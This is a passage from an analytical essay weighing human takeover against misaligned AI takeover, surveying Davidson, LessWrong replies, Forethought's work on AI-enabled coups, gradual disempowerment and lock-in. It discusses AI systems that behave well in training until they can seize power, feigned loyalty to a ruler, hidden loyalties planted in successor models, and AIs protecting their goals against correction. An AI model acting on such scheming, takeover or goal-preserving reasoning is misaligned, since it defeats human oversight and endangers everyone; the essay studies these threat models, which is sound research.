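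A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, thinks good behaviour in training is poorer evidence of good goals than Davidson allows in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. In the commenter's view, a smart enough AI that wants power for any purpose has a reason to be as nice as possible until it can take over. Training responds only to behaviour, so a kind AI and an AI that only wants to make paperclips would get the same reward if both behaved perfectly.

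This objection assumes that the AI already has long-range goals and understands that it is in training. Davidson could answer that a model picks up its values before it is capable of such a plan. The commenter doubts that a half-trained model's apparent goals are a good guide to the finished model's goals. Neither has direct evidence about an AI capable of taking over.

Another commenter questions the comparison with humans, arguing that people behave worse than they talk and that AIs have not yet faced the same temptations. Given similar opportunities and incentives, AIs might behave in much the same way as people. Davidson replies that AIs have more to lose, since one bad act reflects on millions of copies and on the company that made them. That is a good reason to expect decent behaviour from a commercial product, but not from an AI that has taken over, because it would no longer need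 customers.

### Training on automated tasks

Davidson himself worries about extrapolating from chatbots. He expects developers to run short of internet text and to train future systems largely on tasks that a computer can set and score, such as games, software engineering and AI research. Scoring AIs on success would favour whatever drives make them productive. His examples include a desire to make progress minute by minute, an aversion to running late, and a habit of avoiding anything that isn't strictly necessary for the task.

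These drives suit an employee better than a ruler. An AI with mostly these drives could use the future for something "mostly without any value from a human perspective". Developers might still train it to be kind in a final stage, but that stage would be a small part of its training. Davidson still expects some kindness to stick, and he sees no particular reason for such an AI to become selfish. He thinks it might waste large parts of the future but still create a lot that people would value.

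Davidson also expects the mixture to vary by industry. AIs that work in counselling, care, education or sales would get a lot of training in how to treat people, while those in research, logistics or manufacturing might get only a little. This weakens his conclusion, because the AI best placed to take over is more likely to work in AI research than in counselling. Developers could change the mixture. He suggests training a software-engineering AI inside a virtual company, where evaluators sometimes check how it treats its colleagues and customers.

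### Comparing only those who would seize power

Davidson says we must compare the average human who would actually seize power with the average AI that would. Most people would never try to take over the world, and perhaps most AIs wouldn't either, so an AI that takes over might not be nicer than a human who does, even if the average AI is nicer than the average human.

He thinks this makes the AI look worse at first. We know roughly what people want and how much they differ, but far less about what future AIs will want, so we should allow for a wider range of possibilities, some of them very bad. That wider range makes terrible values more likely if only those with bad values seize power.

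Suppose we can score the values of humans and AIs on a single scale, where the average human scores 0 and the average AI scores 1. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 3 for AIs. Only humans and AIs who score below −1 would seize power.

For a bell curve with mean *μ* and spread *σ*, the average score below a cut-off *c* is *μ* − *σλ*, where *λ* = φ(*α*)/Φ(*α*) and *α* = (*c* − *μ*)/*σ*. Φ(*α*) is the share of cases below the cut-off, and φ(*α*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *α*. For humans, *α* is −1, so 16% would seize power. Their *λ* is about 1.53, so those who do have an average score of 0 − 1 × 1.53, or about −1.5. For AIs, *α* is about −0.67, so 25% would seize power. Their *λ* is about 1.27, so those that do have an average score of 1 − 3 × 1.27, or about −2.8, which is worse than the human figure even though AIs overall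 are nicer on average.

Davidson then revises this picture, arguing that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its willingness to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's freedom, and less on whether its values are good. An agent that judges actions purely by their results would want to take over even if it wanted good results, because it could do more good with more power. In an AI, the willingness to cooperate includes corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown by humans. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad values. Some researchers think corrigibility is unusually hard to instil. If they are right, an AI could lack it even if its other values had turned out fairly well.

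Suppose the 16% of humans and 25% of AIs who seize power in the example are instead the least cooperative of each group. Their average score is then *μ* − *ρσλ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between cooperativeness and good values. Their values are on average as good as everyone else's if *ρ* is 0, and the worst if *ρ* is 1.

Suppose *ρ* is 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AIs. Davidson suspects that anyone who seized the world would be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness), so the two qualities probably go together in humans. The averages are then 0 − 0.8 × 1.53, or about −1.2, for humans and 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.27, or about −0.1, for AIs.

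| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all | 0 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 3 |
| Share that would seize power | 16% | 25% |
| Average of those who seize power, if bad values decide it | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Correlation between cooperativeness and good values | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average of those who seize power, if lack of cooperativeness decides it | −1.2 | −0.1 |

The ranking has reversed. All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on the correlation. If it were 0.8 for AIs too, their average would be about −2.0, and they would again be worse than the humans. With the humans' correlation fixed at 0.8, AIs become worse once theirs passes about 0.58. Nobody has measured the correlation for AIs able to take over the world, because none exist.

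The averages also don't show how much the AIs differ from one another. Even with a correlation of 0.3, about 16% of the AIs that take over score below −3, compared with fewer than 1% of the humans. In this model, someone who mainly wanted to avoid the worst scores would therefore choose the human, although the AIs score better on average.

### Takeover as evidence that alignment failed

Several replies on LessWrong argue, in effect, that the correlation for AIs is high. The commenter evhub thinks Davidson is right if alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) is easy, and wrong if it is hard. If it is hard, an AI is more likely to have goals that lead it to take over, and those goals are also likely to be worse, so the two failures would tend to occur together.

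Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. On the scale from the earlier examples, where extinction is worth 0 and a good present-day life 100, life under an AI that took over is worth 70 if alignment is easy and 5 if it is hard. The average is 37.5, slightly above the 35 for life under the tyrant. But suppose an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. A takeover would then be ten times more likely if alignment is hard, so if one happened, the chance that alignment was hard would be about 91%. The expected value of life under the AI would drop to 0.09 × 70 + 0.91 × 5, or about 11.

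This reply seems to me the most serious, and Davidson's correction answers only part of it. An AI could still have decent values after a takeover if alignment is hard because corrigibility in particular is hard. But if the difficulty is that developers cannot reliably instil any goal at all, a takeover suggests that the values failed too. The commenter who thinks training cannot tell a kind AI from one biding its time holds a stronger version of this second view. This commenter already expects any AI capable of taking over to have more or less random goals, so would not be surprised by a takeover or think worse of the AI's goals because of it.

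In early 2025, evhub guessed that Davidson would be right if developers kept training models to predict text, with a little human feedback. But evhub did not expect them to, and thought that heavier use of reinforcement learning that rewards results would make alignment much harder. OpenAI had already used this kind of reinforcement learning for its o1 model. Another commenter agreed that alignment would be harder but still sided with Davidson, arguing that developers choose the training data and can shape an AI's values through it. Davidson's worry about automated tasks puts him closer to evhub than his conclusion suggests.

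### Could an AI's goals be alien?

Davidson disagrees with a related reply, which is that an AI's goals might be so strange that people would find nothing of value in life under it. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AIs both learn, so an AI will care about things that people understand. Developers will also be trying to make it care about good things, and he expects them largely to succeed.

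A LessWrong commenter disagreed, citing the history of machine learning. Systems trained by reinforcement learning routinely end up pursuing something their trainers never wanted, as in the earlier case of the agent that came to value keys over chests. Someone else replied that this shows AIs failing to learn what people meant to teach them, but not that they learn anything people could not understand. The first commenter accepted the criticism. In the simple cases studied so far, researchers can usually put the mistaken goal into words, such as "identify rulers" instead of the intended "identify tumours". The commenter still expected this to become harder as systems grow more complex, but called that an intuition without strong evidence.

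Attempts to look inside neural networks provide some evidence against Davidson. Researchers describe in ordinary language what one part of a network does, then replace that part with something that follows the description. The commenter who raised this evidence says the replacement doesn't work, which suggests that the network's concepts don't quite match the ones people have words for.

Even if Davidson is right about shared concepts, a goal can be easy to understand and still be terrible for people, as maximizing the number of paperclips would be. His case therefore also depends on developers instilling good goals, which shared concepts would make easier but not ensure.

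### Ruinous mistakes

Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, and calls this "a very big deal". An AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely smart, but a human could seize it with an AI's help and then make the big decisions badly himself.

Some of the mistakes he has in mind are familiar, such as a ruler making a threat he cannot back down from or giving in to someone else's. Davidson also mentions the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom's idea that humanity may one day invent something so dangerous that it destroys civilisation unless somebody prevents its use. Others involve more exotic questions, such as how to act if the world might be a simulation, or how to bargain with distant agents whom one can reason about but never contact (acausal trade). It is hard to say how much these last two would matter to ordinary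 people.

In the January version, Davidson supported this by saying that a leader's competence often matters more than good values. But competence helps people only if the ruler wants something good for them. An AI that wants their land will make fewer mistakes in taking it. Davidson also concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice could do just as well. The human ruler in this comparison has such an AI, so an AI ruler would have an advantage only when the human ignored that advice.

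Tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that an authoritarian who fires people for bringing bad news about alignment won't solve it, and that the AI he builds will kill him along with everyone else. This outcome is not certain. Stalin promoted the crank biologist Lysenko and fired geneticists, but he also hired the physicists who gave him an atomic bomb. Still, an attempt at human takeover may end in an AI takeover, which is one reason the probabilities of the two are hard to separate.

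### Few humans want extinction

Many readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* were not persuaded. One commenter recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale suffering, had often discussed the question, and that various LessWrong users had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Another objected that almost no competent human aims for extinction, whereas many of the goals an AI might have would lead to it as a side effect.

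Davidson notes that some humans may not care about extinction as such. A defender of his view argues that no human has ever had the power to do without everyone else, so nobody knows how a person would use it. Hitler needed people's cooperation even while he pursued genocide. The defender finds it plausible that he would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The few he spared would have had so little power that the defender considers the outcome ethically much like extinction.

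The critic answered that once people have food and shelter, most of their desires concern other people. A ruler may want people to love him or to cower before him, but either way he needs people. The defender replied that AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, so the ruler might prefer their company. That is a guess about future tastes, but if it is right, it would weaken one of the tyrant's main advantages over an indifferent AI.

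The critic thought that an outcome in which only 5% of people survived would still be "extremely different" from extinction, because conditions could improve later. On the five measures, the tyrant would do terribly on survival but leave some chance of recovery. Other commenters added that a human ruler can die or change his mind. Davidson doubted that this would help much, because the ruler would ask his AI how to secure his power. I think the critics have the stronger argument, but only about extinction, because a ruler who wants people to cower has a reason to keep them alive but not to treat them well.

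### Suffering without end

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien values would have no such motive, and its developers would try not to give it one. He treats this as one consideration among several. Others go further and claim that an AI obedient to the wrong person would be far worse than one that killed everyone.

People who think a human ruler could be worse start from the difference between indifference and hatred. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but the dead do not suffer. A cruel ruler wants his victims to suffer. In the past, the human body limited what he could do to them, because a torturer who went too far killed his victim. An obedient AI with advanced medicine could keep the victim alive. If it could also copy human minds into software, it could run them for as long as it had energy, stop them from ever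 getting used to the pain, and create as many more as the ruler wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind in software could feel anything, but the concern about advanced medicine does not depend on the answer.

One LessWrong commenter observed that instrumental convergence gives an AI no reason to make people suffer. More land and energy would help with almost any open-ended goal, but more human pain would help with hardly any. Many people, however, want others to suffer for its own sake, and the commenter lists revenge, envy, religious dogma and ideas of justice among their reasons.

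A misaligned AI would not always be strictly worse than a tyrant, because a tyrant could torture people for centuries. Such a tyrant would not be strictly worse either, since his victims would be alive and somebody might one day free them.

### How likely would torture have to be?

Probability does matter for the claim that the AI would be worse in expectation. In the first of the earlier examples, the AI had an expected value of 24 and an ordinary dictatorship was worth 50. Suppose a tyrant has probability *p* of torturing everyone, an outcome worth −*T*, and otherwise runs an ordinary dictatorship. The expected value of his rule is 50(1 − *p*) − *pT*, which falls below 24 once *p* exceeds 26/(50 + *T*).

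So the answer depends on *T*, which people disagree about. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) covers a set of questions about trading suffering against oblivion. One was how sure readers would have to be of going to Heaven before they preferred a world with both Heaven and Hell to one in which death is the end. The blog's author expected readers to split, with strong feelings on both sides.

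A similar question can be used to estimate *T*. Someone chooses between a painless death, worth 0, and a gamble that leads to either a good life, worth 100, or endless torture, worth −*T*. If they would accept the gamble only when the chance of the good life is at least *h*, their answer implies that *T* = 100*h*/(1 − *h*). The table shows how likely torture would have to be to make the tyrant worse than the AI, first if he tortures everyone and then if he tortures one person in a hundred and runs an ordinary dictatorship for the rest.

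| Chance of a good life demanded | Implied value of torture | Threshold if everyone is a victim | Threshold if 1 in 100 is a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | 17% | Never |
| 75% | −300 | 7.4% | Never |
| 99% | −9,900 | 0.26% | 26% |
| 99.9% | −99,900 | 0.026% | 2.6% |

Two people could agree on everything a tyrant might do and still choose differently. One who demands a 75% chance would need to think universal torture fairly likely before preferring the AI, while one who demands 99.9% would prefer the AI if the chance of universal torture were above about 1 in 4,000.

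The table assumes that the AI never tortures anyone, which is too generous. One LessWrong commenter thought that partial alignment could be worse than none, because an AI that cares about people in a distorted way has a reason to keep them around. If the AI has a 0.1% chance of torturing everyone, then for someone in the last row, the threshold for a tyrant who tortures everyone rises from 0.026% to about 0.13%. When torture counts for that much, the comparison depends mainly on whether the AI or the human ruler is more likely to torture people, and death and ordinary dictatorship hardly affect it.

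There is a little evidence on how many people might want such a thing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan said they would create a hell to punish evil people if none existed. That figure includes only people who also chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Few people would meet all three conditions by answering at random. Tetraspace was startled by the finding and took it as a reason to fear what the owner of an obedient AI might choose.

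One percent of humanity is about 80 million people. But agreeing with a statement in a survey is easy, while a ruler would have to give the order, see its effects and still want it. Would-be rulers may also differ from survey respondents. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant expects the very worst outcomes to come from fanatics and malevolent people rather than "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

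Suppose that 12% of those who might seize the world hold this view and that one in twenty of them would act on it. The chance that the ruler tortures people is then 0.6%. If he tortured everyone, that chance would be more than enough to make him worse than the AI for a person who demands a 99% chance of a good life. If he tortured only the 1% he thought deserved it, a person would have to demand a chance of about 99.98% to prefer the AI. But a ruler who could create new victims in software would not be limited to people now alive, which could bring that threshold back down.

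## The case that ordinary people would fare the same under either

Some people argue that, for ordinary people, it hardly matters whether AI alignment succeeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, does not go that far, but it rejects the idea that everything depends on alignment and lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger in its own right. People who expect AI to become far smarter than humans often hold that idea. They assume that humanity will lose power for good if developers fail at alignment, and that the AI will solve the remaining problems if they succeed.

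The LessWrong user YonatanK worries in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (2025) that a small group could use an AI aligned to its own wishes to kill everyone else. People outside the group would die along with their children and nearly everyone they know, just as they might under a misaligned AI. In a comment elsewhere on the site, YonatanK compares AI to the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Misalignment corresponds to the fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That didn't happen, but three weeks later a bomb that worked as intended destroyed Hiroshima.

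YonatanK mostly presents the two dangers as combined reasons not to build such an AI, rather than ranking them. But YonatanK also claims that for the average person's survival "there is no difference between alignment and misalignment", because once machines do the work, a large population is of no use to whoever is in charge. To test this, we need to know what use rulers had for people before then.

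### Why tyrants left people something

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people in 1920s China might prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily every year to bandits who robbed them and moved on. He argued that a roving bandit takes everything because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps other thieves out, can tax next year's harvest too. He gains when people produce more, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and may pay for order and irrigation.

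Suppose people would produce 100 units if they kept all their output, and production falls linearly to zero as the ruler's share rises to 100%. A ruler who takes a share *t* collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). He collects the most at *t* = 50%, where people produce 50 units and he takes 25. At 90% he would collect only 9. He will also build a canal that raises output from 50 to 60, as long as building it takes fewer than the 5 extra units he would collect.

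Now suppose he acquires an obedient AI that produces 4,950 units. People still produce 50, but that is only 1% of the total.

| | People produce everything | AI produces 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's revenue if he takes half of people's output | 25 | 4,975 |
| Ruler's revenue if he takes all of it and they stop working | 0 | 4,950 |
| Share of his revenue lost | 100% | 0.5% |

A general strike would have ruined the ruler before he had the AI, but now it would barely affect him. He still has some of the incentive Olson describes, because a greedy ruler would rather collect the 25 units that people yield than forgo them. He loses that incentive if the AI could produce more with the land, water and energy that people use. If it could produce 200 units, he would gain 175 by taking these resources away from them. He would then face the same choice as the indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and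 Soares's model, which strips the human region of resources if it gains by doing so.

A ruler also needs people to keep him in office. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "selectorate" for everyone with some say in who rules. The "winning coalition" is the part of this group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It may be millions of voters in a democracy and a few dozen generals and party bosses in a dictatorship. The ruler keeps the coalition's support with public goods, which benefit everyone, or private rewards, which only its members receive.

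For example, a ruler might have 1,000 units to spend, enough to give the country clean water worth 1 unit to each resident. If he has 50 essential supporters, he can give them 20 units each instead, and they will prefer that. If he has 100,000, each would get only a hundredth of a unit, so they would rather have the water. The theory therefore predicts that a dictator will buy villas for his generals, while a democratic government will build waterworks. A ruler whose army and police are machines has no essential supporters, so he doesn't need to provide either.

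A farmer under an ordinary dictatorship gets little directly from the ruling coalition, but he may have a son in the army. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its soldiers and police, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does.

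### What an obedient AI would replace

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove both restraints. An AI that surpassed human experts and could control robots might replace a dictator's soldiers, officials and workers while obeying him alone. Strikes would fail because the AI would do the strikers' jobs. A ruler who had needed human allies to seize power could then replace even the closest of them.

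Estimates of the supply and cost of AI labor help show why such a ruler would not need to hire his subjects. Forethought estimates that if AI systems match the brain's computing efficiency by 2030, one company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production. These figures depend on a very uncertain assumption, and robots still need a lot of technical progress. But if they are even roughly right, a person would have to work for under a dollar an hour to compete, and the 25 units in the example would soon shrink.

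A would-be ruler wouldn't have to automate a whole army first, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him, or a company executive could have one generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until the loyal systems reached the army. Forethought does not think AI would be this obedient by default. It expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law, and recommends that they refuse orders to help with a coup and that different officers control different weapons. If these safeguards worked, machines could restrain a tyrant much as reluctant soldiers did in Leipzig. But if a tyrant already ruled through AI, the safeguards would have failed.

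Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a ruler stops needing his subjects' taxes. Forethought and Kulveit et al. both cite them as evidence that governments answer less to citizens whose money they don't need. But living standards vary widely among oil states. Qatar supports its citizens generously, while in Equatorial Guinea the ruling family grew rich and most people stayed poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

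Qataris live well but have little say in how they are governed. The comparison with oil monarchies is therefore much stronger evidence that ordinary people would have equally little influence under a misaligned AI and a human tyrant than that they would be equally comfortable. The comparison is also incomplete, because even the richest oil monarch needs armed men to stay in power.

### Losing influence without a takeover

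Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody seized power and every AI did what its owner asked. They say economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human labour. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income.

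Ordinary people could lose power without anyone intending it. Suppose AI becomes cheaper than any human worker. Firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. Wages may rise for a while because some tasks still need people, but in a model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they collapse before automation is complete. Governments then collect most of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to care what voters think. Elections may continue, but ministers rely on AI to advise them and to draft and interpret laws that no human can understand.

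Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford to live because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

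People might lose their influence to an AI, to a human ruler or to nobody in particular, so keeping AI out of a tyrant's hands would not be enough to preserve that influence. A gradual loss differs in that people would start out with votes, property and courts, which they could use to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues are not very hopeful about this. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that politicians and companies would be acting against their own interests if they resisted.

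### If small differences in values are fatal

What those in power want matters more if they don't need people. One argument for the tyrant was that he shares most human tastes, even if he is selfish. In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how much those shared tastes matter.

Carlsmith starts from a common argument about AI, Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile", meaning that a future can lose nearly all its worth if one ingredient is missing. An AI that understood pleasure but not boredom might have people repeat a single perfect experience forever. The argument relies on the idea that two sets of values can agree about familiar choices but disagree about extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines around San Francisco that share the same track for a few stations and then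 run to opposite ends of the region. Nearly every moral theory condemns stealing from the poor, but an agent able to rearrange a galaxy would act on its theory's most extreme conclusions, where the theories disagree.

The argument that small differences in values are enough to ruin the future applies to humans as well as to AI. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most things today with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. Yet classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Selfish people differ even more, since each wants things for themselves. If the argument is right, almost any human ruler would ruin the future in almost everyone else's eyes, and a tyrant would be no better than a misaligned AI.

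Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks the fragility argument is far from conclusive, and that many humans would do much better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. But he argues that anyone who uses the argument against AI has to explain why it doesn't also apply to people.

Whether ordinary people would fare the same under either may depend partly on how the ingredients of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten ingredients, and a ruler who cares about only nine of them divides 100 units of resources evenly among those nine. If the value of a life is the product of the ten amounts, the missing ingredient reduces it to zero. But if each ingredient adds the square root of its amount, the total is 9 × √(100/9), or 30, which is only about 5% less than the 10 × √10, or about 31.6, that people would get from an even split over all ten.

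Real lives probably have ingredients of both kinds. Air belongs to the first and music perhaps to the second, and a human ruler is much less likely than an AI to forget about air. LessWrong readers made a similar reply to Carlsmith. One observed that hardly anybody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and that most people also care about what others want, for the others' own sake. If a man wants his daughter to have whatever she wants, optimising harder for his wishes would serve hers too, even if their tastes differ. That reader thought a human's values might retain this concern for others, "if you pick the right human". But people who seize the world are not a random sample, and their concern may cover a daughter but not eight billion strangers.

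A ruler might also satisfy his own wants and have plenty left over. In another reader's example, people who want tasty food for themselves and don't mind if others starve could still all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. If a ruler's palaces and amusements used 1% of the world's resources, he could feed everybody else from the remaining 99% without giving up anything he cared about, so even very weak goodwill would be enough. Carlsmith notes that an AI's wants might be limited in the same way. The comparison then depends on whether a tyrant's wants are more likely to be limited than an AI's, which seems plausible for food and comfort but less so for glory.

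One reader disagreed with all of this and thought a share of the future would be worth nothing in the hands of either an average human or a paperclip maximiser. As evidence, he cited a newspaper story about a British lottery winner who spent a fortune on drugs and parties. The winner also gave £1 million each to his mother, aunt and sister. One tabloid story proves very little, but it illustrates why ordinary people would have to worry about generosity that stops at the family.

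Ordinary people can also settle for much less than Carlsmith asks for in his argument. A ruler could use entire galaxies in ways they consider wasteful and still leave them alive on Earth. One commenter, replying to YonatanK, thought the leaders of great powers were capable of terrible acts but generally not of killing everyone. He expected that if they gained overwhelming power, they would strip rival nations of technology and reduce their people to living as peasants. Another commenter feared that the owners of an automated economy might kill the poor for using too many resources and to prevent a rebellion. Once machines made rebellion hopeless, the owners would fear it less, but they would still be tempted by the resources.

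A third commenter, Seth Herd, assumed that a "god-tyrant" would wipe out most people, but thought the tyrant would probably then rebuild civilisation and preserve a lot of human values. That would be a catastrophe for Herd and everyone he knows, but humanity would survive. YonatanK objected to treating billions of deaths as the milder option. Both could be right, because Herd is comparing humanity's prospects and YonatanK is comparing an ordinary person's. An ordinary person's chance of survival is the same under either only if the ruler would kill about as readily as the AI, and there is little evidence for that.

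### How dictatorships have ended

The equality view most needs testing on recovery. Dictatorships have not lasted long by historical standards. Barbara Geddes found in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) that military regimes since the Second World War had lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. If a regime has the same chance of ending every year and lasts 23 years on average, its chance of surviving a century is about 1.3%.

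When a dictatorship ends, another often replaces it. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another, though even these gave people another chance at better government.

Most dictators who lose power lose it to their own side. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 who fell by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, including 205 whom insiders removed in coups. The table lists all five ways these dictators fell, with a judgement of how far each would still be possible after a takeover.

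| Route | Share of the 303 | Under an AI-equipped ruler | Under a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 68% | Closed once he has replaced his allies | No human insiders |
| Popular uprising | 11% | Nearly closed, since machines do the policing | Nearly closed |
| Public pressure for democracy | 10% | Open only if he chooses to give in | Open only if the AI values what people want |
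| Assassination | 7% | Possible, but his AI may carry on | No single body to kill |
| Foreign intervention | 5% | Closed, since he rules the whole world | Closed |

On these routes the two rulers look very similar to each other and quite unlike Stalin. The table leaves out natural death, which every dictator so far has faced, but which has ended fewer dictatorships than one might hope. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten.

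A regime can survive and still become much less brutal. As the economist Bryan Caplan notes in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended without war or revolt. After Stalin and Mao died, Khrushchev and Deng, who had less faith in the system, relaxed it. Caplan therefore regards succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. He worried that longer lives for leaders could remove this weakness, and that officials of a world government would have no freer countries to envy. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

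### What AI would do to the remaining exits

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether advanced AI could remove what made past regimes unstable. They list foreign intervention, internal revolt, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favour new values. Human institutions drift partly because each generation understands the founders a little differently. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, with enough copies to correct any errors, and check its AI workers against that record. Those workers could also watch for rebels and repair damage.

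Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that the technology would allow this, not that anyone will do it. Their conclusion applies equally to a tyrant's goals and a misaligned AI's. A ruler could leave orders for his AI to carry out after he died, and no successor would relax them as Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's. If the ruler and his AI had closed off every way out, people would be as firmly locked in under him as under a misaligned AI.

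People ruled by a human with a machine army could still regain their freedom if he changed his mind. He might have grandchildren, find religion or get tired of ruling. A misaligned AI is less likely to change its mind if Omohundro is right that capable AI systems would protect their goals, though Southan and colleagues dispute part of his reasoning. If a ruler has a 1% chance each year of freeing people, he has about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years. An AI with a 0.01% chance each year would have about a 0.5% chance over the same period.

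These rates are invented, and a change of mind can also go the wrong way. A ruler who began mildly could turn cruel, especially if secure power changes his character. He could also prevent himself from relenting by telling his AI to ignore any later doubts of his as weakness or an enemy's trick. A longer life would prevent the succession that Caplan was counting on, but it would also give the ruler more time to change orders that might otherwise outlast him. The equality view is therefore weakest on recovery. People would have a somewhat better chance of recovery under a living human ruler than under an AI that protects its goals, though a far smaller chance than East Germans had.

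### Whether the ruler would keep control of his AI

All of this assumes that the ruler stays in charge. But the AI that installed him might only have pretended to be loyal, as Forethought warns. An openly misaligned AI would be less dangerous in this respect, because fewer people would risk using it.

The commenter who doubted that great powers would exterminate everyone also doubted that any ruler could control a superintelligence for long. He expected a "sorcerer's apprentice" situation in which humans were nominally in control but the AI did nearly all the thinking behind each decision, and so did most of the ruling. This conclusion seems hasty, because a lazy king who leaves everything to a faithful minister still gets what he wants. But a ruler who cannot follow his AI's reasoning has no good way to tell whether it is doing what he wants, and he will probably have dismissed the people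 who could have helped him check.

In the earlier example, life under a misaligned AI had an expected value of 24 and life under the tyrant 35. If the tyrant has a chance *r* of losing power to his own AI soon after the takeover, the expected value of his takeover is 35(1 − *r*) + 24*r*, or 35 − 11*r*. At *r* = 50%, his advantage falls from 11 to 5.5. In the version with worse torture, where life under the tyrant was worth only 15, the expected value becomes 15 + 9*r*, so the risk of losing control makes his takeover look slightly better. In both versions, the two outcomes become more alike as *r* rises. If no human could keep control of such an AI, ordinary people would end up under the AI whichever takeover came first, and the choice would affect only how long they first lived under the tyrant.

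## Whether a misaligned AI would keep humans alive, and on what terms

If a misaligned AI took power, people's survival would depend on whether it had a reason to spare them. It might care about them slightly, gain from trading with them, decide that killing them would be dangerous or use too many resources, or expect another powerful agent to reward it for letting them live. Different kinds of AI would have different reasons, and how people lived would depend on the reason.

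### How little it would cost

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*², so its share of the light is *R*²/4*d*². The figure above uses 6.4 million metres for *R* and 150 billion metres for *d*.

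An AI that kept humans alive might lose more from delay than from leaving them sunlight. Very fast industrial growth could boil the oceans or use up the planet for materials, so an AI that wanted people to live would have to build more slowly at first. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, guesses that keeping people physically alive would delay this growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the whole planet would take more than keeping people in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, which most people would not choose, might take only a trillionth.

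Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that these small fractions should not reassure us. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. An indifferent AI would likewise have no reason to leave Earth its sunlight. If an AI did have a reason, even a weak one might be enough, because it would be giving up so little.

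### A very small amount of care

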